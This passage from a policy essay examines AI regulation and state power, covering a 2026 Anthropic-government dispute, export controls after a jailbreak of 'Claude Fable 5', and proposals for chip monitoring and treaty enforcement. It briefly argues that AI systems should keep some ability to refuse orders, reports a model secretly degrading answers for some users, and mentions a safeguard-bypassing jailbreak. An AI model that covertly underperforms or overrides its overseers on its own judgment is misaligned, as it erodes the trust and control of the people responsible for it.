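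He gives examples of how such a leader might use them. If a model tells people that the government's tariffs are a mistake, officials can call it manipulative and forbid its release. If it won't help with mass surveillance, they can call it a threat to national security. And if it refuses an order because of its own sense of right and wrong, they can call that autonomy risk.

The accusation of autonomy risk would be the hardest to answer, because many safety researchers fear AI systems that disobey the people in charge of them. A law written in good faith to restrict uncontrollable AI might also cover a military robot that refused to fire on a crowd. Patel wants AI systems to keep some ability to refuse orders. He cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and broke protocol by not reporting it to his superiors.

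He cites the Patriot Act of 2001 as a precedent for the abuse of a vague term. The act let the government demand records that were "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect the phone records of almost everyone in the country, on the theory that some might become relevant. The programme ran for years under a secret court order before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

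Patel accepts that some regulation is probably inevitable and that coordination could reduce some of the dangers. But he doesn't know how to design an agency that a government would not be tempted to use to control everyone else. He would rather ban particular destructive acts that would be illegal if a human did them, such as cyberattacks. Such bans would not deal with loss of control over AI.

### Ball's view of the state

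Dean Ball, the classical liberal who compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, also fears the state. Court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* show that he and Patel joined the same brief supporting Anthropic. But Ball wants Congress to pass a law.

In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that making superintelligence is a political act even in a healthy society, because it affects the sovereignty of the state. No company can do that and expect the government to stay out. If Congress sets no rules, officials will make them up as they go along, and their decisions will depend on whom they like. Ball therefore wants a statute that limits the government as well as the industry.

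He does not want a Food and Drug Administration for AI, but he uses the agency as an example of how officials can be limited. Its statute lists the grounds on which it may reject a medicine. The agency has to explain a rejection in detail and in writing, and the company can appeal, first within the agency and then to the courts. An official who dislikes the head of a drug company therefore can't easily ban its medicines for that reason.

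Following the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Ball also separates questions for voters from questions for specialists. Voters and their representatives should decide how much catastrophic risk to accept and what counts as unfair conduct. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it at first secretly made the model's answers worse for people who asked for help with advanced AI research. Recognizing that this was unfair took no technical expertise, and Anthropic soon backed down. But whether a particular way to get round a model's safeguards is dangerous is a technical question. Ball would leave such questions to competing private bodies under public supervision.

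### The supply-chain designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

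On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, though neither cited a statute.

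The formal designation followed on March 3 and rested on two laws, from 2011 and 2018, that let the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of sensitive computer systems. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael justified it on the grounds that Anthropic might alter Claude or make it stop working, that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

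The Pentagon had a reasonable case for buying its AI elsewhere. A summary on Stratechery, Ben Thompson's business newsletter, calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable. Patel imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the army's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, if he thought a war unjust. No army could depend on such a supplier, and Patel says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused to use Claude too. He objects that the government tried to destroy Anthropic instead of taking its business elsewhere.

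On March 9 Anthropic sued in California over the 2011 law and in Washington over the 2018 law. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while the case continues. In her order, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. But she found that the government had probably gone further to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all". On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

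By contrast, the court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not to punish a supplier for openly enforcing its contract, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to obey the Secretary or risk the same label.

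The two laws differ in a few words, and these words mattered a great deal.

| | 2011 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which acts count | Sabotage, malicious additions, or otherwise to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" a system |
| Does an open refusal to allow some uses count? | No, according to Judge Lin | Yes, according to the majority in Washington |
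| What happened to the designation | Lin struck it down | The court upheld it |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. This supports Patel's warning about vague terms, but it also suggests that Congress can protect a company by wording laws carefully. A better definition would not have settled the disagreement between Lin and the majority about the government's motives, however. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, and the majority thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

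CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

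### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

Much less is known about the government's second clash with Anthropic, because the courts did not rule on it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had given a few approved users a model called Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking. Fable 5 was a public version with strict safeguards. According to Hyperdimensional, a few days after Fable 5's release officials learned of a jailbreak that bypassed some of its safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Anthropic did not. The government then imposed export controls that barred anyone, anywhere, who was not a "U.S. person" from using Fable or Mythos.

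Export controls normally keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign countries. American law can also treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no way to check which of its users were U.S. persons, so to comply with the export restriction it had to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. By some accounts it also stopped using them internally, because some of its own employees were foreigners.

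The jailbreak was apparently the reason, but Ball could find no text of the decision. He did not know which officials had made the decision, how serious the jailbreak was, or how clearly they had described it to Anthropic. The company had some grounds for thinking it was free to release the model, because an executive order Trump signed on June 2 had set up voluntary testing before release and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing.

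Ball compares the decision to banning a useful cancer drug indefinitely because a handful of patients were hospitalized. He also thinks Anthropic was naive to release the model without clear approval when it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. One reader of his essay compared this criticism of Anthropic to asking an assault victim what she had been wearing.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sides with the government on the main issue. It argues that people who say Mythos was not powerful enough to justify such drastic action are missing the point, because a later model will be. This is a good reason for the government to have the power to stop a release, but not to use that power on a model that may not have needed stopping.

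The newsletter also asks why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what Anthropic claims to want. The company can answer this fairly well, because Amodei's proposal ties such a reversal to a failed test, and nobody has published a test that Fable failed or a standard it was supposed to meet.

Negotiations ended the ban. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them. He says the government was satisfied after several agonising rounds. Leicht thinks the government had overreacted because it did not feel included in the decision to release the model.

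The episode changed how other companies behave. When OpenAI tried to release its next series of models, officials told it to wait, and it did. Leicht thinks no sane developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first. So the United States now has something close to a licensing system, although Congress never voted for one and the president disclaimed it in his order.

### Old laws or new ones?

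Patel would say these cases confirm his fears. If officials can stretch a law about suppliers and a law about exports this far, they could do more with a law written to control AI. Lin's ruling supports him, because she found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". A government that would do this over a contract might also refuse a licence to a company that criticised it.

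But the government already had the powers it used. Patel himself points out that the statutes the Pentagon relied on had nothing to do with AI, so the absence of an AI law did not protect Anthropic. Leicht suggests that under the export rules and the Defense Production Act, a president could quickly turn a private AI company into something like a government body. Opposing new laws is therefore not enough to keep the state away from AI.

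A narrow new law would constrain the executive only if it also limited the executive's existing powers. Suppose Congress passed a licensing law with clear standards and a right of appeal, but left other laws unchanged. An official who lost an appeal under the new law could still impose export controls. Congress would have to add that the executive may block a model's release within the United States only under the new procedure. It would also have to rewrite the 2018 definition to exclude suppliers that openly refuse some uses. Without such clauses, Patel would be right that a new law only adds to the government's powers.

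The supply-chain case is better evidence of how officials behave than of how AI safety laws work. The government was punishing a company that wanted limits on how the military used a model, not restricting a dangerous model. This should worry supporters of restrictions as well as opponents, since officials who punish a developer for caution may not enforce safety rules for the sake of safety.

The Fable controls are closer to what supporters want, and they may have been justified. The government was right to act within days if the jailbreak gave anyone who could pay a tool for attacking hospitals. If the jailbreak only produced a few embarrassing answers, the government took a useful product away from its users without good reason. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and that would be a serious fault in the process even if the decision was correct.

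Both cases also involve the same administration and the same company, which the administration regarded as a political enemy. They do not show how often governments would misuse such a power. But a single government can do serious harm with it, so legislators should write the law on the assumption that a hostile official may use it.

### Definitions, reasons and deadlines

A law can define "catastrophic risk" in specific terms. California's reporting law, SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few listed causes, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping the control of its developer or user. Criticising tariffs or refusing to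 help with surveillance would not meet this definition.

Applying a definition like this still takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether a risk is foreseeable and material. California uses the definition only for duties such as reporting, so nobody knows how well it would work if an official could use it to ban a model. Precise rules also go out of date quickly, as Amodei complained about an earlier Californian bill. Legislators could reduce this problem by listing the kinds of harm in the statute and letting an agency update the tests but not the list.

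Publishing the reasons for a restriction is easy and probably does more good than it seems to. The Pentagon had to give the court its memorandum, which allowed Anthropic to read and answer it. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to Claude once the model was running on the government's classified systems. The government then backed away from its claim about such access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its only remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic. The memorandum's complaints about the press also became some of the best evidence of retaliation. In the Fable case, outsiders had nothing comparable to examine.

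Some reasons for a restriction have to stay secret, since publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers. But the government could show them to a judge and to company staff with security clearances, and give the public a summary. Leicht is worried because the government already plans to classify its decisions about which models count as frontier.

A company can use the reasons it receives only if a court hears its case in time. Lin suspended the designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but Anthropic reported that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had already stalled. More than a hundred business customers had written to ask what the announcements meant for them. Hegseth's ban had no legal force, but it did much of this damage because customers did not wait to find out whether he had the authority to impose it.

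Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the majority in Washington did. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because the main statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for suing federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but not merely that it was unreasonable.

A short deadline would help with the delay. The law could let officials block a model immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal judges already face a similar limit when they issue a restraining order without hearing the other side. The government could then act as fast as it did against Fable, but would have to produce its evidence within two weeks. This is also a reasonable answer to Mowshowitz, who wants officials to be able to block a model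 before arguing about it.

Sunset clauses apply the same idea to whole laws, which expire after some years unless legislators renew them. They suit AI because nobody knows how dangerous it will be in five years. But the part of the Patriot Act that the NSA relied on to collect phone records in bulk had a sunset clause. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, renewed it several times, and ended the bulk collection only in 2015, after Snowden told the public about it. Legislators can't judge whether to renew a power if they don't know how officials are using it, so a law with a sunset clause also needs to require officials to report how they use the powers it gives them.

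### Who should judge the models?

In its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons, the Pentagon wanted Claude without limits, and it also decided whether the limits made Claude a risk to national security. An agency that judges a supplier it is bargaining with has the same conflict of interest as an AI company that chooses its own evaluator.

The executive order of June 2026 repeats this arrangement. According to Leicht, it has the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, decide which models fall under the new security rules. The government should listen to the NSA because of its expertise in hacking, but it would be safer to leave the decision to a civilian agency that doesn't build frontier models or buy them for its own operations. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a template for investigating AI incidents. The board can demand evidence after a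 plane crash but can't make rules, so it has less to gain from a particular finding.

Leicht prefers outside evaluators. After the attack on Hugging Face, two of them, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht thinks many people who worry about AI safety would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had investigated instead. He argues that if outside evaluators become better than the NSA at testing models, officials can no longer say that only the security services are competent to judge.

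An evaluator's independence depends largely on who chooses it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. AI developers would likewise prefer a lenient evaluator, so the competition that Ball and Hadfield hope for could lower standards. If a minister chose the evaluators, he could drop any that disagreed with him. To avoid both problems, a civilian agency could approve a group of evaluators and assign one to each model at random, with the developer paying a fixed fee.

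A hostile government could still ignore a favourable report or threaten the people who wrote it. But it would then have to block the model despite published evidence that the model was safe, and a judge would find it harder to defer to an unsupported claim about national security.

### Leicht's case for an early law

Leicht expects governments to take control of AI whether or not anyone writes a careful law. He calls this securitisation, meaning that governments treat a technology as a matter of national security and put it under the control of the people responsible for security. States did this with tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He thinks AI is easier to control than most past technologies because it depends on large data centres, enormous investments and the government's goodwill.

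He describes the process as a ratchet. Something alarming happens, officials overreact, and after protests they reverse most, but not all, of what they did. The Fable controls fit this pattern, since the government lifted the ban but companies still ask for permission. Later steps may be hardly noticeable. Once the NSA sees every model weeks before the public, an official who dislikes a model can take longer to test it, or return a phone call on Monday instead of Friday. Companies would find these delays harder to challenge in court than a ban.

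Leicht does not blame this on bad people, because he thinks most officials would rather not have the job and act because the risks are real and someone has to. He is more hopeful than Patel because reluctant officials may be glad to share the work with a civilian agency or outside evaluators. He admits that none of his proposals would stop a government determined to abuse its power.

Leicht wants Congress to pass a minimal law soon, and thinks the best available one is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that provides for outside evaluators. Congress might write a better law if it took longer, but the executive would keep gaining powers in the meantime. He thinks waiting for a disaster would be even worse, because laws made in a scramble give more power to the executive. His example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of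 September 11, 2001.

The argument about timing is convincing, but a law written in a hurry can also be vague, which is what Patel fears. Congress could avoid much of this danger by legislating on procedure first. It could set rules about who may block a model, what reasons they must give, how soon a judge must hear the case and which other powers they may not use instead. These rules would be worth having however dangerous AI turns out to be. Legislators could then debate compute limits and licences separately, and take longer over them.

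Leicht hopes that people who fear AI and people who want it to advance quickly will work together, since both have reasons to distrust the security services. They could probably agree on the procedure, though they would still disagree about whether the government should have the power to block a model at all. But at present the government is using that power without any of these limits.

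## How much control would enforcement need, at home and abroad?

The American government's clashes with Anthropic involved one company in one country. A lasting restriction would have to bind other countries too, and perhaps one day anyone with a powerful computer. Some critics think only a police state could enforce a restriction that broad.

### The fear of a global police state

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compares a country that breaks a ban on advanced AI to a tax haven. Governments would collectively raise more money if every country kept capital taxes high, but a country that cuts them attracts investors, so tax havens survive. Barnett thinks a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Enforcing the ban everywhere would therefore probably require a world government,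 and creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

Enforcement would have to cover individuals too, because training keeps getting cheaper. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling computing prices could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better training algorithms lower the cost further, and many of them come from small experiments and published papers. To stop this progress, governments would have to police what researchers tell one another. Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a worldwide police state, though he is uncertain. He also fears that the damage would outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects how East Germans vote.

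He does not claim that supporters of a pause want this, but a short pause can turn into a long one. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that became part of a plan to give up nuclear energy altogether.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause is dangerous whether or not every country joins. If some stay out, research moves there, and the countries that paused may be tempted to attack them. If all of them join, the global government that enforces the pause makes more likely a permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself.

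### When anyone could destroy the world

Two philosophers have argued that some technologies would make very intrusive control hard to refuse. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mix of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity may have avoided one partly by luck. An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If people could have built one by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, cities might not have survived.

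Bostrom says the world would be vulnerable to such an invention because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use the weapon. One remedy he considers is extremely effective policing combined with global government. In a passage that Barnett quotes, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Computers examine the recordings and pass suspicious ones to officers. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently dangerous invention would give people a strong reason to want something like this, though he does not propose introducing it now.

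Michael Huemer, the anarchist who called political authority a moral illusion, reached a similar conclusion with obvious reluctance. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Technology keeps giving people larger effects at lower cost, and almost any technology that can do great good can also do great harm.
2. If this continues, a single person will one day be able to destroy the human species cheaply.
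3. Among eight billion people, at least one will want to.
4. Banning only the dangerous technologies may fail, because nobody can foresee them all, and defences may fail because destroying things is usually easier than protecting them.
5. The remaining option is to monitor everyone closely at all times, including government officials.

The third step requires very little pessimism about human nature. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to destroy everything, there would be 80 of them.

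Huemer asked his readers for a better answer. One objected that the state is itself the best tool yet found for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed but replied that this doesn't address the threat from a lone madman. Another reader suggested making manufacturers and sellers liable for what their customers do, so that they would check their customers carefully. This seems a good idea while few firms make the dangerous product, but useless once people can make it at home.

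Training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips, unlike making a bomb in a kitchen. Bostrom's and Huemer's arguments therefore do not show that governments must watch everyone to limit AI today. They would apply if training became cheap enough for one person to build a dangerous system alone.

In that case, a world that never paused AI would also have to stop individuals from building a system that might kill everyone, and it would probably face the problem sooner. Barnett's argument counts against a pause only if going ahead leads to something better than a police state, such as safe AI systems that can protect people from dangerous ones. That may happen, and Barnett is optimistic about how well AI will behave, but his case then depends on the danger being low, as it did with the surgeon.

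### Technologies that countries have held back

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who has studied technologies that people chose not to develop, replies to Barnett and Belrose in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). In the 1970s, experts expected nuclear power to supply more than half of America's electricity by 2000. Regulators then raised the requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense, and companies finished no reactor begun between 1978 and 2013. The industry stagnated while the rest of the economy grew, without the nuclear war or dictatorship that someone told in 1978 about the lack of new reactors might have expected.

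Heninger gives other examples. Scientists and activists have prevented most research into cooling the planet artificially, although no law plainly forbids it. Police in China arrested a researcher who had edited the genes of human babies. Innovation also depends on a few places with skilled people, capital and good laws, so when regulation crushes an industry in one country, the industry often does not reappear in another.

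These cases show that governments can hold back a technology without policing everyone, because most researchers want a legal job and most investors want a legal profit. But nuclear power had substitutes, such as coal and gas, and nobody expected it to do all human work. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and went on making them in secret. Heninger also says that most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, so we can infer little from it about whether a ban could last for centuries. He doubts that a police state would do better for that long, because it too would collapse once the next generation stopped believing in it.

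### Plan A

Two designs describe particular controls in detail. The first is *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, which recommends a course called Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities step by step, stop for some years at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

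Neither government has to trust the other. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. The forecasters think they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The rules that Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists are:

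1. Chip factories register with the government and admit inspectors.
2. Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
3. Data centres register, admit inspectors and show that they are secure against hackers. If they train AI, they publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they say they are.
4. The chips eventually carry software that lets either Washington or Beijing halt them at any time.
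5. After 2030, big companies may not produce new open-weight models.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares the chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, admit inspectors and guard their stocks, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can read. The drug controls annoy doctors and patients a great deal and sometimes contribute to shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and nobody thinks the controls have turned America into a police state. There are fewer chip factories than medicine factories, so he expects the chip rules to be easier to enforce.

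Alexander admits that Plan A would take the chip industry from about averagely regulated to one of the most heavily regulated, and that its ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. To make up for the ban, companies would publish their research so that others with enough chips could build comparable systems, but Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would pass the ban without the publishing requirement. Phones and laptops would not need to be restricted for now, because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world. If production roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them until manufacturers redesigned the chips so that they could not train AI.

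The comparison with Xanax is good but selective, because the same American statute covers cocaine. Alexander himself points out that banning cocaine led to police raids without warning and Mexican drug cartels. A few licensed factories make Xanax for customers who mostly want to obey the law, while cocaine comes from many hidden producers. AI chips will resemble Xanax as long as training an AI takes thousands of them.

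Pharmacy regulation includes nothing like the power to halt chips remotely. If hospitals and banks came to depend on AI, either government could shut down part of the other's economy. Each would hesitate because the other could retaliate. But an American president could also halt an American company's chips, and the dispute over Claude suggests that Congress should not leave that decision to the executive alone.

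### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much longer halt, perhaps lasting decades. Peter Barnett and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The November 2025 draft treaty would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than developers used for dozens of existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

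Within 120 days, each country would have to gather every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models. The draft exempts smaller clusters because even 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations.

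Inspectors could work inside the data centres, install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A country would have to let inspectors into suspected secret sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. People who reported violations could get asylum abroad.

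The limits on research are far more intrusive. Countries would have to prohibit work that makes general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. The ban would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Medical AI and other narrow uses would remain legal.

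Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Watching hundreds of people is very different from making everyone wear a collar. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues also note that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even in a private laboratory, and that until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. The encryption precedent is not very encouraging, since encryption spread around the world anyway.

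Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a long halt would fail without it. They accept that governments could abuse parts of the draft treaty, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair, but it does not justify every control in the draft, because a shorter or looser agreement might also keep those few people from gaining such power.

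### Better algorithms and the limit on compute

The research limits exist because a fixed amount of compute can produce more capable AI every year. In Carlsmith's example, if the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level after 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years.

In general, if the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, an actor with 1/*k* of the leader's compute catches up with today's leader after

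log *k* / log *g* years.

Halving every eight months reduces the requirement by a factor of 2.8 a year. Peter Barnett reports newer estimates of this yearly factor that range from 3 to 60.

| How fast the compute needed falls | With a tenth of the leader's compute | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold a year (Carlsmith's example) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
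| 10-fold a year | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold a year | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

The range is enormous, and planning depends on which row is right. If the first is right, a limit on compute could hold for several years without any limits on research, but if the last is right, officials would have to lower the limit almost as soon as they had finished registering the chips.

All these estimates come from years in which companies spent huge sums on experiments. A cap on compute would make many experiments impossible, and Heninger expects money and talent to leave a field that cannot use its results. Progress would therefore probably slow under a ban, though nobody knows by how much. Based on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, Matthew Barnett thinks human-level AI should eventually be possible with about 10²⁴ operations. That is the draft treaty's limit,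 so if he is right, the limit would eventually have to come down.

Plan A slows research but requires companies to publish what they find, while the treaty forbids both the research and its publication. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that somebody might publish a method so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and that rules about data centres would then be no help. A co-author replied that restricting speech has its usual drawbacks and would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another reader pointed out that secrecy is risky too, because if only Washington and Beijing knew such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

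Plan A's limited duration is therefore an advantage. Plan A aims to finish the safety research before training becomes cheap, so that nobody has to search homes for computers. If the research takes longer than hoped, the planners would face the same choice as everyone else between letting the limit fail and adding more intrusive controls.

### Can inspectors watch chips without watching people?

Several critics of Plan A said that such chip rules amounted to a "global panopticon". Whether the name fits depends partly on how much inspectors have to see of what people do with the chips. At present, inspectors can learn a good deal without reading anybody's messages. Scher and colleagues explain that training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. If the owner has to use slow cables, the chips can run a finished model but cannot easily train a large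 one.

Monitoring could become more intrusive for two reasons. First, governments might stop trusting the equipment. Peter Barnett says they could then demand to see everything the chips were doing, or have the chips switched off, with foreign inspectors confirming it. Second, someone might train a model so dangerous that merely running it has to be illegal. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, so no country could prove that it had deleted every copy. Officials would then have to control what people do with AI, even on small clusters, as well as how companies train it.

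Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that running existing models was not yet dangerous in this way. That may soon change. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, just running it could produce better algorithms. A limit imposed later is therefore more likely to need the kind of surveillance its opponents fear.

Smuggling makes enforcement harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. Plan A allows for 1.5% of chips to stay hidden, which would be about 30,000 H100s if applied to China's total. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, that many H100s could reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than ten hours.

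The smugglers were hiding the chips from American officials, though, not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could presumably find most of them if it wanted to. It is harder to know whether China would tell the Americans about all of them. The forecasters think a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of success in their scenario, so neither government would find it worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might run one anyway, because the agreement would slow America down whether or not the project succeeded.

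Military computers are probably the hardest case for enforcement. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check compliance with some AI agreements, but thinks detailed rules for mobile devices in fields such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Militaries are also unlikely to want rivals inspecting their data centres. The draft treaty lets sensitive sites have more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors. This protects secrets, but it also reduces monitoring at the sites where a government would be most likely to hide something.

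In the discussion of a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of Plan A conceded that, in his view, the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with companies keeping no record of a much larger share of what people ask their AI systems. If he is right, a government could not claim that the plan required it to read people's conversations.

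### Force against countries that never agreed

Inspectors can go only where a government lets them in. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside an agreement built one. He meant conventional weapons, not nuclear ones. He argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, so countries that bomb the data centre are defending their own citizens. The target would know the rule in advance and could avoid the strike by not building the system, and Yudkowsky thinks this separates lawful force from other violence.

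Under the draft treaty, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware anywhere if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it must try sanctions and diplomacy first. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

Members would have agreed to this, but under international law a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. The case for bombing an outsider must therefore rest on self-defence. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, which they call pre-emption. Far fewer accept preventive war, which aims to stop a danger that may arise later. Building a data centre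 is not an armed attack, so bombing one would in most cases be preventive.

Morality may allow more than the law does. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a state may sometimes strike before an attack is imminent. The other side must clearly intend to injure that state and be actively preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. A country building superintelligence might meet the last two conditions but lack the intent to injure, since it would probably be hoping for wealth and cures.

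But people may sometimes defend themselves against a danger that nobody intends. Suppose a country is building a dam that its neighbour's engineers expect to burst and drown a million people downstream. If the builders ignore every appeal, the neighbour would surely be justified in wrecking the machinery before the reservoir fills. As with the man who has a dangerous machine in his garage, the justification depends on how likely the disaster is. If the engineers disagreed as widely as AI experts do, most people would want the neighbour to wait, or at least to persuade an impartial body first.

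The draft lacks such a body. Its executive council would review each attack, but it would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. An American president could therefore bomb a data centre and veto a finding that the attack was wrong. A right of self-defence would also belong to everyone. If the danger is as great as Yudkowsky thinks, Brazil could claim the right to sabotage data centres in Texas today, because Brazilians have not agreed to the risk either.

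### The danger of escalation

Even a justified strike can start a war. Let *e* be the amount by which a strike reduces the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and *w* the chance that it leads to a nuclear war that kills one billion. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves more lives than it costs on average if

8*e* > *w*.

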